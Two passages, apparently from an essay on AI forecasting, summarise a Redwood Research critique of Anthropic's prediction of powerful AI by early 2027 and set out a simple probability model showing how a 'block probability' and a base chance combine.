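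Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* tests Anthropic's forecast by asking what would have to happen along the way. It puts the chance of powerful AI by early 2027 at about 6%. It gives Anthropic some credit for making a prediction, but calls the lack of intermediate predictions unfortunate. Such predictions would let readers see a forecast going wrong before its final date. Critics should make them too. For example, someone who expects continual learning to still be missing in 2032 could predict how well systems will do on a particular test in 2028.

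A low block probability is also no evidence by itself that transformation will come early. If b is the block probability and g is the chance of transformation by T when the deficit doesn't block it, then:

P(transformation by T) = (1 − b) × g

With b at 0.27 and g at 0.10, the chance of transformation is about 7%. Proof that the deficit would never matter would raise the chance only to 10%, because the other obstacles would remain, so an enthusiast who refutes the critic's argument still has to make a case for g. With b at 0.64, the highest figure in the comparison of Patel and Kokotajlo, the same proof would raise the chance from under 4% to 10%.
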